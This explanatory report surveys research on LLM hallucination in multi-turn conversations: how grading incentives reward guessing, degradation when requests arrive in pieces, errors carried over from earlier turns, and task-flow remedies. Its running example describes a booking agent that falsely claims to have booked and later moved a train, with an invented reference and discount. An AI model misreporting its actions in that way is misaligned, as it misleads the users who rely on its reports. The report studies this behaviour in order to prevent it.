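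1. Divide all plausible statements into a set of valid ones, V, and a set of errors, E.
2. Set a quiz in which half of the statements are valid ones from the training text and half are errors chosen at random. The task is to tell them apart.
3. Use the language model to take the quiz. If its probability of producing a statement is above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors, count the statement as "valid". Otherwise count it as "error".
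4. The model's performance on the quiz then sets a minimum for how often it produces errors:

error rate ≥ 2 × quiz error rate − |V|/|E| − δ

The term |V|/|E| is small when there are many more ways to be wrong than right. A question about a person's birthday, for example, has one right answer and 364 wrong ones. The last term, δ, is the difference between the total probability the model gives to statements above the threshold and their share of the training text. Pretraining pushes δ toward zero, because a model that gave these statements too much or too little total probability could improve its predictions by rescaling that probability.

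The factor of two comes from the two ways to fail the quiz. If the model gives an error a probability above the threshold of 1/|E|, it produces that error more than twice as often as the error appears in the quiz. The model can also fail by giving valid statements probabilities below the threshold. When δ is zero, all the statements below the threshold have the same total probability under the model as in the training text. The valid ones can account for very little of this total because the model gives each of them such a low probability, so the rest goes to errors. A model that gets 10% of the quiz wrong will therefore produce errors at least about 20% of the time.

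Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can only know the ones it has seen, whereas it can learn spelling from patterns. For such arbitrary facts, Kalai and colleagues show that the hallucination rate after pretraining should be at least about the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training data. If 20% of birthdays appear once, the model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. Models rarely make mistakes about national capitals, which appear many times in the training data. The reasoning builds on Alan Turing's method of using the number of things seen once to estimate how much remains unseen.

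This rule does not explain every common hallucination. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, a revised version of the paper published in *Nature*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) discuss references to books and articles. Real references usually appear many times online, so the rule gives little reason to expect errors, yet models have often invented false ones. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a neural network may simply store titles less well than a database does.

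The theory also began with a narrow definition of a fact. According to *Innovation* (2026), a 2024 version by Kalai and Santosh Vempala left out the user's prompt and treated a statement as a fact only if the source of the training documents could contain it. By this definition, a model trained on Wikipedia would hallucinate whenever it said something absent from Wikipedia. Later versions include prompts and let the model answer "I don't know", but most of their examples are still facts about the world rather than details of a user's booking.

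None of this makes hallucination inevitable. A model that always answered "I don't know" would never state a falsehood, though it would be useless and predict text badly. OpenAI's research summary *Why language models hallucinate* also argues that hallucination is not inevitable, because models can decline to answer when they are uncertain.

### Grading that rewards guesses

After pretraining, developers train a model further, partly to reduce false statements. Kalai and colleagues argue that hallucinations persist through this stage because most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined graded answers this way. A model that guesses therefore tends to score higher than one that admits uncertainty, and developers use such scores to choose their data, methods and models.

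Suppose a test question asks when the Friday train leaves, and the model is 30% sure that the answer is 09:15. Under right/wrong grading, guessing has an expected score of 0.3, and "I don't know" scores 0. If a wrong answer instead costs three points, the expected score of a guess is

0.3 × 1 − 0.7 × 3 = −1.8

and "I don't know", which still scores 0, becomes the better answer. In general, a penalty of t/(1 − t) makes guessing worthwhile only if the model's chance of being right is greater than t. For a threshold of 75%, the penalty is 3. (The 2025 paper gives it as 2, which is a slip.)

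| Penalty for a wrong answer | Guess when above | Expected score at 30% confidence | Expected score at 80% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| 1 | 50% | −0.4 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 75% | −1.8 | 0.2 |
| 9 | 90% | −6.0 | −1.0 |

The *Nature* version includes an experiment with four models and the 4,326 questions of SimpleQA. The researchers added a check against guessing, in which the model answered each question twice and declined to answer if it judged that the two answers disagreed. The shares of wrong answers below are calculated from the published scores and may be off by a point because of rounding.

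| Model | Correct | Wrong | Correct with check | Wrong with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 61% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 42% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 36% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 34% | 20% |

The check removed between a third and two thirds of the wrong answers, but every model's accuracy fell. A developer who looked only at accuracy would reject the check. Kalai and colleagues therefore propose stating the scoring rule in each question. They did this, and where wrong answers carried no penalty, they had the model choose the better of its two answers. The check then improved every model's score at every penalty they tried.

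This shows that common tests discourage a useful safeguard, but not that the tests are the reason models guess. Showing that would require comparing models trained identically except for the grading rules, and neither version of the paper reports such an experiment.

One result also suggests that incentives are only part of the problem. The models declined more questions when the stated penalty was higher, but at penalties of 3 and 9, all four still scored below zero without the check, so they would have done better by declining every question. Guessing may be a habit from training that an instruction only partly overrides. The models may also have been overconfident, in which case a new scoring rule would help only if training with it also taught them to judge their confidence better.

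Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that users rarely say how sure they want a model to be. Their three outcomes (correct, wrong and "I don't know") also leave out the train agent's best options, asking or searching, though they note that right/wrong grading gives no credit for asking for clarification.

### Requests that arrive in pieces

Users often leave out details and add them later. Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, tested how well models cope with this by splitting complete instructions from existing benchmarks into pieces, a process they call sharding. In one original problem, Jay can make 20 snowballs an hour, two melt every 15 minutes, and he wants 60. In the split version, the user first asks only how long it will be before Jay is ready for the snowball fight, then gives the hourly rate, the target and the melting rate one at a time.

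A language model proposed the pieces, and the researchers reviewed them by hand and ran trials to filter out instructions that had lost information. In the conversations, another model played the user and revealed at most one piece per turn, choosing whichever fit best. The tested model was not told that more information was coming. If it gave several answers, its best one counted, which gave it an advantage over a model with only one attempt.

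The experiment covered 15 models, 600 instructions and six tasks, with ten runs of each instruction in each condition. Besides the complete instruction and the gradual version, the researchers tried giving all the pieces in a single message, to see whether the rewording alone did any damage. GPT-4.1 had these scores out of 100:

| Task | Complete instruction | All pieces in one message | One piece at a time |
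|---|---|---|---|
| Python functions | 96.6 | 88.7 | 72.6 |
| Database queries | 93.0 | 86.5 | 46.0 |
| Tool calls | 94.7 | 98.5 | 62.9 |
| Math word problems | 91.7 | 89.7 | 70.7 |
| Captions for tables | 54.6 | 54.4 | 28.6 |
| Summaries with citations | 26.5 | 26.8 | 13.3 |

Across all models and tasks, scores were an average of 39% lower when the instruction was split across messages than when it was given whole. When all the pieces were in one message, models kept 95% of their original score, so rewording explains little of the drop. In a smaller test with GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, splitting an instruction into two pieces was enough to cause a problem.

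Laban and colleagues distinguish lost ability from lost consistency. *Aptitude* is a model's 90th-percentile score across repeated runs of an instruction, and *unreliability* is the gap between its 90th- and 10th-percentile scores. Suppose a model's average falls from 90 to 60. It might now fail the same four instructions out of ten every time, a loss of aptitude. Or it might still be able to complete nine out of ten but succeed in only about two runs out of three on each, a loss of reliability. Aptitude fell by 16% on average, while unreliability rose by 112%, so the models could usually still do the task, but whether they did so in a given conversation depended much more on chance.

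Making the models' word choices less random did not solve this. At the lowest randomness setting, GPT-4o's better and worse runs still differed by about 30 points when the information came in pieces, compared with about 3 points for complete instructions. Repeating all the user's earlier messages in each new one raised GPT-4o's average on four tasks from 59.1 to 65.3, still far below its 93.0 with complete instructions.

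Translation was an exception. When the user supplied a German document two sentences at a time, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini translated it about as well as when they received it all at once. Each pair of sentences could largely stand alone, so the models did not have to guess what was coming. This suggests that missing information hurt performance more than the number of turns did.

### Answers that come too early

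Laban and colleagues suspected that models were assuming the missing details and answering too soon. They grouped the coding and math conversations by when the model first attempted a full answer. The average score rose steadily from 30.9 when the first attempt came in the first fifth of the conversation to 64.4 when it came in the last fifth. They could not do the same for the other four tasks because models usually attempted an answer to those in the first turn.

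The pattern fits the researchers' explanation, but it is a correlation. Harder problems might lead models to answer both early and badly. The stopping rule may also matter, since each conversation ended as soon as the model answered correctly. If the researchers measured progress by the turns that took place, every correct first attempt would fall in the last fifth of its conversation, and the gap would look larger than the effect of waiting. Their description is unclear about how they measured progress.

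Other findings support this explanation. Correct programs from the gradual conversations were 27% longer than correct programs from complete instructions, which suggests that the models kept code based on assumptions they no longer needed. Shorter replies were also associated with higher scores in five of the six tasks. Laban and colleagues think this is because longer replies contain more assumptions. The two reasoning models they tested, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, wrote replies about 33% longer than the other models' replies and did no better.

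Most of these results measure task success, and a wrong database query may come from either an invented requirement or a forgotten one. The summaries give a more direct count of inventions. About 4% of the citations in first-turn summaries pointed to documents the user had not supplied.

A model could ask for a missing detail instead of assuming it. Laban and colleagues cite Shaikh and colleagues, who found in conversation logs that people were 15 times more likely than language models to ask follow-up questions. The simulated users in Laban and colleagues' own experiments were in some ways easier to work with than real ones, because they never changed their minds and always eventually supplied everything the model needed.

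### Newer models

The effect has shrunk but not disappeared. The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*, a news report from February 2026, describes new tests by Laban's team. The average fall was 33%, down from 39%, and some models lost only 10% to 20% on Python tasks. *TurnWise* (2026), which uses a different test, also found that GPT-5 Chat did worse in longer conversations than in single-turn ones.

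Handa and Azad (2026), in *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?*, ran a larger test with ten models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemma 4. They took 750 questions that each required several facts, such as one about a film made by the actor who voices a certain character, and split them into clues. Without access to documents, the models' scores fell by 17% when the clues came one at a time. The scores fell by 11.7% when software searched for documents using everything the user had said so far, and by 16.3% when it used only the latest message. The models' answers also varied more from run to run, with unreliability up by 47%.

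Part of the loss in their test came from the search software rather than the conversation. Some search methods found worse documents as soon as the question was reworded, even when one message contained all the clues. Other methods found the right documents over the course of the conversation, but the model failed to combine them. This second problem is closer to the one Laban and colleagues describe.

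*SCB* (2026), a benchmark for spoken conversation, found that four commercial voice systems scored 5.0 to 25.3 points lower when they heard information in pieces than when they heard all the pieces at once. GPT-4o Realtime, the best of them, still scored higher with pieces (76.6%) than with the original complete instruction (70.0%), so for that system the wording mattered more than the timing.

*ToolTurns* (November 2026), a benchmark of conversations with tool calls, tested more recent models. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 74.7% on opening requests and 68.6% on the second follow-up, while GPT-5.4-mini dropped only 2.1 points from a much lower starting score. The follow-ups were new requests rather than missing pieces of the first one. The automatic judge also had no access to tool results from earlier requests, so it may have marked down answers that reused them correctly. For both reasons, these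 drops can't be compared directly with the 33% or 39%.

Researchers disagree more about how to fix the drop in multi-turn performance than about the drop itself. *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2026) attributes it to a gap between what users express and what models understand, and argues that larger models alone will not close that gap. It proposes a second model that rewrites the user's messages as explicit instructions. In *Found in Conversation*, Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026) instead trained small models to respond to information given gradually as they would to a complete instruction. The models then reached 92% to 100% of their single-turn performance. Both results fit the view that the models can already do the tasks. The second suggests that training can fix much of the problem, at least in small models and on similar tasks.

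A model's own earlier answers may also cause some of the drop. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026) reproduced the drop on math problems and found that removing the model's past replies reversed part of it.

### Explaining the train reply

The user's request for a train from Oxford to London on Friday was like the first message in one of Laban and colleagues' conversations. It gave the aim but left out the departure time and any discount. Each invented item in the reply has a different likely explanation:

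- **The 09:15 departure** fits an early answer best. The agent needed a time and supplied one without asking or searching. A reward for guessing could be the reason it did so, because a morning departure time has a fair chance of being right.
- **The railcard** is harder to explain as a guess, since nobody had asked about discounts and mentioning one could only add an error. The agent may have copied a habit from conversations in which booking staff often mention railcards, much as the workers in Dziri and colleagues' study added facts that their source texts did not contain.
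- **The reference TX41** resembles an unknown birthday. A model can learn what booking references look like but cannot work out a particular one. If references consist of two letters and two digits, there are 67,600 of them, so a guess would almost never earn a point. The agent more likely included one because confirmations usually do.
- **The booking itself** may also come from imitation. In a written record of a customer-service chat, "You're booked" often follows a request like this one, and the record may not show the work that staff did in the booking system. A grader who read only the reply might also have rewarded the claim during training, whereas one who checked the booking database would not.

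The transcript can't show which of these explanations is right, because all of them would produce the same words. Some experiments could narrow them down. If the user gave a departure time and said they had no railcard, and the agent repeated those details correctly but still claimed to have made a booking, early assumptions would not explain the claim. If the agent ran a search once its instructions stated a penalty for errors, it had probably been guessing when it could have checked. Repeating the original request many times would show whether it always chose 09:15 or a different time in each run. To find out whether the agent learned false confirmations from its training conversations, someone would need access to those conversations, and ideally would retrain the model without those confirmations, as *FaithDial* did.

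## Do a model's inventions carry over into later turns?

Because a model processes its own past replies again in every turn, an invented detail can serve as the starting point for later ones.

In the next turn of the train booking example, the user, who now believes they are booked on the 09:15 with reference TX41, asks whether they will be in time for an 11:00 meeting near the station. The agent says they will, because the 09:15 arrives at 10:20. The user then asks to travel an hour later, and the agent, which still hasn't made any tool calls, replies that it has moved booking TX41 to the 10:15 and kept the railcard discount.

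| Turn | Claim | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | The user is on the 09:15 | Repeated from turn 1 |
| 2 | The train arrives at 10:20 | New, but about an invented train |
| 2 | The user will be in time | Follows from the invented arrival time |
| 3 | The reference is TX41 | Repeated from turn 1 |
| 3 | The railcard discount applies | Repeated from turn 1 |
| 3 | There is a 10:15 | New |
| 3 | The agent has moved the booking | New, and impossible without a booking |

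Some of these claims repeat earlier inventions and others build on them. The user's request to change the booking also adds a second mention of it to the history. Both stem from the agent's first reply, but the booking now looks better established.

### Mistakes that make new mistakes likelier

A history full of mistakes may also lead a model to make unrelated new ones. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, call this self-conditioning and test it with simple addition. The model receives a list that pairs five-letter words with whole numbers between −99 and 99. In each turn the user names a word, and the model adds that word's number to a running total. All but the two smallest models were almost perfect on the first step, so they had the knowledge and the plan they needed.

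A turn counts as correct if the model adds the right number to its previous total, even if that total was wrong, so the score counts only new mistakes. If a model has a constant chance *p* of getting each step right, its chance of completing *t* steps without an error is *p*^*t*. At 99% per step, it would have a 50% chance of completing 69 steps. Qwen3-32B, the best model in this test, fell below a 50% chance within 15 steps. Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the conversations went on, so the models were not accumulating errors at a constant rate.

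To find out why, Sinha and colleagues replaced the models' past answers with artificial ones containing a chosen share of errors. Even when every past answer was correct, accuracy was lower at turn 100 than at turn 1, which is an effect of length. Accuracy at turn 100 fell further as the share of errors rose, and because the history was equally long in each case, the errors caused this extra loss.

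Larger models stayed accurate over more turns, but they were no better at handling earlier mistakes. Models with more than 200 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) were nearly perfect at turn 100 when the history was correct, but they also got worse as the number of errors in the history increased. A model trained to continue text in the most likely way may also continue a pattern of wrong answers.

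Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering did not have this problem, even when every past answer was wrong. Their reasoning did not refer to their earlier answers, so they presumably recalculated the total from the words. A booking agent can't always do the same, because when a user asks it to move "my booking", it has to find out what happened earlier from either the history or the booking system.

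### The same question after different histories

Addition is very different from giving advice. *KnowMT-Bench* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested a range of models on 801 questions about medicine, finance and law, asking each question alone and then as the last of two to five questions on the same subject. The earlier questions led up to the last one without giving away its answer, and the model wrote its own replies to them. Unlike in HalluHard, the final question was the same in both conditions, so a harder question can't explain a worse answer.

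The factual score combines the share of an answer's statements supported by a reference answer with the share of required facts the answer covers. The hallucination score counts only contradictions of the reference answer, so it misses invented details that the reference doesn't mention.

| Model and condition | Factual score | Hallucination score |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B, question alone | 24.02 | 3.49 |
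| Llama-3.3-70B, after earlier turns | 21.16 | 4.25 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, question alone | 19.67 | 3.57 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, after earlier turns | 17.15 | 3.77 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B with retrieval, question alone | 42.92 | 1.98 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B with retrieval at every turn | 43.15 | 2.14 |

Longer conversations made the answers wordier, but neither score got steadily worse with more turns. Chen and colleagues therefore blame the content of the models' own replies. To test this, they replaced weaker models' earlier replies with GPT-4o's, and the final answers became more accurate and contained fewer contradictions.

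This supports their explanation but doesn't prove it, because GPT-4o's replies may have helped by supplying useful facts rather than by containing fewer errors. A model may also leave out a fact it gave two turns earlier, which would lower its factual score even if it made no mistake.

Retrieval helped far more than the earlier turns hurt. Searching at every turn with only the current question worked best. Using the whole dialogue as the query lowered the factual score to 39.97, perhaps because the query included the model's earlier errors. The gain over the single question is only 0.23 points, and the hallucination score is still slightly higher. Chen and colleagues say that retrieval reverses the decline, but it is safer to say that it removed most of the gap in one small model.

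They also told Llama-3.3-70B to rely mainly on its own knowledge instead of the history. Its factual score rose to 23.11, but its hallucination score also rose slightly, to 4.34.

### Removing earlier replies

If a model's own replies cause problems, a developer could leave them out of the history. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026) tests this on 350 real conversations of five to ten rounds, using four models from the small Qwen3-4B to GPT-5.2. Each model answered the same user messages with the full history and with four reduced versions of it, and GPT-5 judged which reply was better. The table counts the models whose replies with the reduced history were better, about the same, or only slightly worse.

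| What the model received besides the current message | Models whose quality held up |
|---|---|
| Earlier user messages and a one-sentence summary of each reply | 3 of 4 |
| The last exchange only | 3 of 4 |
| Earlier user messages only | 1 of 4 |
| Nothing | 0 of 4 |

The replies in these histories came from the original conversations, which users had mostly held with other models. When the histories contained each model's own replies instead, two of the four models did better with user messages alone than with the full history.

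The losses were small partly because 36.4% of the later user messages could stand alone. Removing the assistant's earlier replies did the most harm when the user was following up on one of them. One user asked for references, then complained that "the second one" was not working. Without the earlier reply, a model can't identify the reference. On follow-ups, GPT-5.2's replies without the assistant history won only about 30% of comparisons.

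The researchers also had Claude Haiku 4.5 check 729 of GPT-5.2's replies for harmful carry-over. It flagged 104 (14.3%), in 59 of the 150 conversations. The largest group was 39 replies in which GPT-5.2 stuck to the content or direction of an earlier reply despite a new instruction. Another 30 reused unsuitable code. In one case, the user asked for a different method of plotting data, and GPT-5.2 kept a setting that worked only with the old method.

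False facts accounted for 27 of the flagged replies, or 3.7% of all the replies checked. In one case, Qwen3-4B wrote a research paper that listed *The Bell Jar* and *The Handmaid's Tale* among novels with child narrators, although adults narrate both. The user then supplied a different text and asked for an abstract of it. The text mentioned neither novel, but the model put both into the abstract.

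To separate the effects of carry-over and length, the researchers replaced GPT-5.2's earlier replies with unrelated text of the same length and generated new answers to the messages that had led to the three largest groups of flagged replies. None of the new answers had the problem. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because unrelated text contains no false fact or faulty code to repeat. Some of the problems might also have disappeared by chance if GPT-5.2 had answered again with the original history.

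A system could drop earlier replies from the history only when the model doesn't need them. The researchers trained a small classifier to make this choice. Using it kept over 99% of the performance achieved with the full history, but this still took 87% of the tokens, and the classifier predicted the judge's preferences only weakly (F1 of 0.61).

### False statements from the user

False information can also come from the user, and the model produces unsupported content if it agrees or adds details. A news page from the Rochester Institute of Technology, *Research reveals which popular generative AI chatbots lie*, gives an example. If a user asks whether the film *Good Will Hunting* has a scene that refers to Adolf Hitler, ChatGPT will probably say correctly that it doesn't. After a nudge from the user, many models agree that there is such a scene and describe it.

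The University of Arizona's *Study: Generative AI succumbs to conversational misinformed pressure and argument* (2026) reports on research published in *Scientific Reports*. The researchers repeated false statements to seven models during long conversations. GPT-3.5 was the most likely to reaffirm these statements and Claude 3.5 Sonnet the least. All seven did worse on obscure topics, and some alternated between accepting and rejecting the same statement.

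DeepSeek-R1 appeared to be the easiest to persuade with argumentative prompts, but mostly because the researchers couldn't reliably interpret its sarcastic answers. Four models, including GPT-4o, corrected all their errors when given a second chance, but a user who believes the false statement has no reason to give them one. All seven models are now old, so we can infer little about current ones from the ranking.

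Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *MM-Snowball*, study false statements about images. Their benchmark has 4,992 conversations of six turns, of which they used 2,000 for testing. The first two questions are about things that are really in the picture. The third takes something false for granted, for example by asking why an animal is running when there is no such animal. The fourth refers back to the false detail with a word like "it", and the fifth asks the model to draw a conclusion from it. In the last turn, the user tells the model to look closely at the image again. These are the percentages of correct answers for four of the 11 models:

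| Model | Turn 1 | Turn 2 | Turn 3 | Turn 4 | Turn 5 | Turn 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed-1.6 | 65.6 | 37.8 | 69.3 | 64.0 | 62.6 | 78.3 |
| GPT-5 | 68.0 | 39.0 | 46.7 | 51.9 | 49.4 | 77.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 62.3 | 35.0 | 51.0 | 24.3 | 10.6 | 74.4 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 61.4 | 31.6 | 1.7 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 33.1 |

Jiang and colleagues argue that the growing text gradually suppresses what the model has seen in the image. The recovery in turn 6 does show that most models could still use the image. But the questions also change from turn to turn. Accuracy fell by almost half in turn 2, before the user had said anything false, probably because questions about details and positions are harder than questions about which objects are present. The fourth and fifth questions depend on the false detail, so the user keeps reinforcing it. The benchmark shows that models often go along with false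 premises, but it doesn't isolate the effect of their own earlier replies.

To fix this, Jiang and colleagues developed a method that feeds image information back into the model when it is uncertain, and compares its predictions with and without the dialogue history. The method raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B's accuracy in turn 5 only from 3.15% to 3.50%. Telling models to look again was associated with much larger gains, but a user would have to suspect a mistake before giving that instruction.

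### Finding the faulty turn

A system could also look for the turn that went wrong and repair only that one. *Where Did We Go Wrong?* (Morosini, Sun and Perakis, 2026) describes a method called Loci, which starts when a user rejects a proposal. It needs a list of everything the user might want and a record of how the assistant interpreted each exchange.

For example, a train agent has recorded that the user wants to travel on Friday, before 18:00 and without changing trains. It offers a train that meets all three requirements, but the user turns it down. In fact, the user had said "not before 18:00". Four other trains are available:

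| Train | Recorded requirements it breaks | Weight | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friday 19:00, direct | Time | 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.081 | 33.2% |
| Friday 20:00, direct | Time | 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.081 | 33.2% |
| Friday 09:00, one change | Changes | 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.081 | 33.2% |
| Saturday 19:00, one change | All three | 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001 | 0.4% |

Loci calculates a weight for each train by multiplying one factor for each requirement. In this simplified version, the factor is 0.9 if the train meets the requirement and 0.1 if it doesn't, assuming the agent understands users correctly 90% of the time. Dividing each weight by the total (0.244) gives the probability that the user wants that train.

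A requirement's score is the total probability of the trains it rules out. The time requirement scores 66.8%, the one about changes 33.6% and the one about the day 0.4%, so the time is the most likely mistake. The scores can add up to more than 100% because several requirements may be wrong at once. Loci deletes the requirement with the highest score if that score is above an upper threshold, asks the user to confirm it if the score is in a middle range, and carries on if the score is low.

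Morosini and colleagues tested this in guessing games played by the small model Llama 3.1 8B. After a wrong guess, Loci needed a further 8.1 interactions on average to reach the right answer, compared with 20.2 for checking turns with the user from the latest to the earliest and 41.8 for starting again. The model was poor at finding its own mistakes. When the system checked every suspect turn with the user, it needed 41% fewer interactions if the turns were chosen by Loci rather than by the model.

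Loci's advantage over starting again was smaller in conversations about bookings and similar tasks, into which the researchers had inserted errors. Loci needed 2.63 interactions, compared with 3.17 for starting again. Deleting suspect requirements without checking them took fewer interactions than Loci's mixed approach, probably because one question was enough to recover a lost detail.

These tests measured how quickly the assistant recovered, not how many unsupported claims it made. Loci also treats the user's goal as fixed, so it could count a change of mind as an error by the assistant.

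### What each remedy loses

The false booking shows how differently these remedies work:

| Remedy | Effect on the false booking | What it can lose |
|---|---|---|
| Drop earlier replies | Removes the 09:15 and TX41 from the agent's side of the history | Real results the agent reported, and anything the user refers back to |
| Summarize earlier replies | May keep it, since "booked the 09:15" is a fair summary of the false reply | Details the user asks about later |
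| Retrieve evidence | Exposes it, if the agent looks up TX41 in the booking system | Time, and accuracy if the search uses a poor query |
| Repair one turn | Does nothing until the user rejects something | Extra questions, or a correct requirement deleted by mistake |

Retrieval suits bookings best because it is the only one of these methods that brings in new evidence, but the useful source for a booking agent is the booking system, rather than the documents that helped in KnowMT-Bench. Dropping the agent's earlier replies would remove the false confirmation but leave the user's request to change "the booking", which could lead the agent to invent one again. Repair works well for misunderstood requirements, but a user who believes TX41 is real has no reason to reject it.

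According to *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, coding tools such as Claude Code and Cursor save space by discarding older tool outputs or storing them elsewhere. In a booking agent, this could remove the tool results from the context but leave the agent's own descriptions of them. It would be safer to keep the results and drop the descriptions.

### Length, early mistakes and harder questions

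Length by itself matters most in long, repetitive tasks, especially for smaller models that answer without reasoning first. It probably doesn't explain a large model's mistake in the third turn of a short conversation, since the largest models in the addition test were nearly perfect after 100 correct turns.

An early mistake is more likely to be the cause if the same unsupported detail keeps coming back, or if the model does better once someone has corrected its earlier replies without shortening them. If the model keeps following an old instruction after the user has changed the task, its old replies may be the cause, even though they were correct when it wrote them. Starting a new conversation with the current requirements would probably help. If the model gives the same wrong answer when the question opens the conversation, the question is too hard for it. Missing information was a further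 cause in Laban and colleagues' experiments, where users supplied their requirements one at a time.

A developer could test the train agent by replacing its first reply with an accurate statement that it has found a 09:15 train but not yet booked it. If the agent still claims in the third turn to have moved a booking, its original first reply was not the only cause of the error.

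## What is a task flow, and where can it prevent invention?

A task flow can prevent some inventions, whereas dropping or repairing earlier replies deals with those already in the conversation. It is an explicit description of a task that states which values the agent needs, what order the steps come in, which actions the agent may take, and when it may tell the user that the task is complete. *FlowAgent* (2025) gives the example of booking a hospital appointment. The agent asks for a hospital, department and time, looks up the available appointments, confirms the details with the user and makes the booking. Other papers call such a description a workflow, a procedure or a standard operating procedure.

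### A formal definition

Two recent papers define flows mathematically, and each covers something the other leaves out. Khoury, Lin and Mishra (2026), in *SAGE*, define the values a task needs and the test for completing it. Burdisso, Villatoro-Tello and colleagues (2026), in *DialFork*, define the agent's actions and how the conversation moves from one step to the next. Combining the two, and adding a condition for each action, gives a flow with seven parts:

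W = (S, F, ≺, A, P, δ, O)

- **S**, the schema, lists the slots and the type of value each can hold, such as a date or a whole number.
- **F** is the set of required slots, so F ⊆ S.
- **≺** is the permitted order. If x ≺ y, the agent must fill slot x before slot y. Slots that ≺ does not compare can come in either order.
- **A** is the set of actions, such as asking a question, searching or booking.
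- **P** gives each action a precondition. P_a(s) is true if the agent may take action a when the dialogue state is s.
- **δ** is the transition function. It takes the current state s and an event e, and gives the new state s′ = δ(s, e).
- **O** is the outcome test. O(s) is true if the agent may tell the user that the task is complete.

In Burdisso and colleagues' version, the event is always something the user says. A booking agent's state also has to change when a tool returns a result, so e can be either. (Their paper also uses S for the set of conversational states and O for the agent's objective, so its formulas look more like Khoury and colleagues' than they are.)

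*TOD-Flow* (2023) represents preconditions as Boolean expressions, which join true-or-false statements with "and", "or" and "not". If step C requires both A and B, its precondition is A ∧ B, which is false while only A is complete.

### A flow for the train booking

The train agent's schema could look like this:

| Slot | Type | Needed before booking? | Permitted source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Origin and destination | Stations | Yes | The user |
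| Day | Date | Yes | The user |
| Passengers | Whole number | Yes | The user |
| Railcard | Card type or "none" | Yes | The user |
| Train | One row of the search results | Yes | The search tool, then the user's choice |
| Fare | Amount of money | Yes | The search tool |
| Reference | Text | No | The booking tool |

The last column does the most to prevent invention, and published schemas contain parts of it. *KLUE* (2021), a collection of Korean language tests, marks some slots as available only after the system has confirmed a booking. Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for The Schema-Guided Dialogue Dataset* lists "result slots" separately from required and optional slots.

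The origin, destination and day come before the train, because the search needs them. The agent can ask about passengers and railcards at any point before it books. The main conditions are:

- P_search: the state holds the origin, destination and day.
- P_book: all the required slots are full, and the user has agreed to this train at this fare.
- O: the booking tool has returned "confirmed" with a reference.

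In the original conversation, the user's request fills the slots for origin, destination, day and passengers and leaves the other four empty. O is false. Under these rules, each invention in the agent's reply fails at a different point:

| Claim | Why the flow rules it out | What the agent has to do instead |
|---|---|---|
| The train is the 09:15 | The train must come from a search result, and the agent has run no search | Search and offer the results |
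| A railcard discount applies | The railcard value needs a statement from the user, who has mentioned no railcard | Ask whether the passengers have one |
| The booking exists | O is false because no booking call has succeeded | Get the user's agreement and call the booking tool |
| The reference is TX41 | The agent must copy the reference from the booking tool's result, and there is no result | Wait for the call to succeed |

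Suppose the search returns trains at 09:02 and 09:32. The user chooses the 09:32 and says that neither passenger has a railcard. The agent reads back the details and the fare, and the user agrees. The agent then calls the booking tool, which returns "confirmed" and a reference. O becomes true only at this point, so the agent may not say "You're booked" until then.

The flow would also have changed the third turn, in which the agent claimed to have moved booking TX41 to a later train. An action for changing a booking could run only if the state held a confirmed booking.

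These rules apply to the dialogue state, but the user sees only the reply. A model that writes its replies freely can leave the train slot empty and still tell the user about the 09:15. The system therefore also needs to apply the same rules to its replies.

### Five mechanisms and their gaps

**Asking for missing values** helps prevent answers given too early, a likely source of the 09:15. In *Towards Scalable Multi-Domain Conversational Agents* (Rastogi, Zang and colleagues, 2019), the system must have a value for every required slot before it calls a service. Optional slots have default values that the user can override. With a default of "no railcard", the train agent would have one less question to ask, but the user might miss a discount.

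This kind of rule checks only whether a slot is full, so if the model fills it with an invented railcard, the agent won't ask the user about it. A required field may even encourage invention, because a model that must supply a card type before booking can always produce a plausible one.

Reading the values back to the user helps with some of these errors. Jurafsky and Martin call this explicit confirmation and note that it makes misunderstandings easy to correct but is slow and awkward. It works for values that the user knows, such as the day, but not for a false reference, which the user has no way of correcting.

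**Requiring evidence for each value** keeps a task flow from accepting an invented value just because the slot is full. Khoury and colleagues call a value unsupported if it does not follow from the dialogue history and the user's latest message. For a booking agent, the evidence must also include tool results. The agent's own earlier replies should not count as evidence, and Yu and colleagues' auditing instructions also exclude them.

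Evidence can be wrong, for example when a timetable still lists a withdrawn train. Users can also make false statements, and so can the language models that play users in tests. Baek and colleagues found that their simulated user sometimes made up approvals and task details, which an agent could have acted on.

An agent can also take a value from a real source and misstate what it means. *Beyond Task Completion* (2026) describes an agent that presented the per-passenger price, $1,197, as the group total, which was $3,591. A check that only looked for $1,197 in the tool results could have passed this answer. The check also has to compare what the number stands for, which is harder to automate.

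**Limiting the available actions** restricts the model to steps that make sense at that point. *Widening the Dialogue Workflow Modeling Bottleneck in Ontology-Based Personal Assistants* (2020) describes a graph of steps in which conditions enable or disable each step. In its first-aid example, which body part is bleeding determines the next branch of treatment. A fixed list of actions also prevents calls to nonexistent tools, which Guan, Wang and colleagues count as "action hallucination" in *Evaluating LLM-based Agents for Multi-Turn Conversations* (2025).

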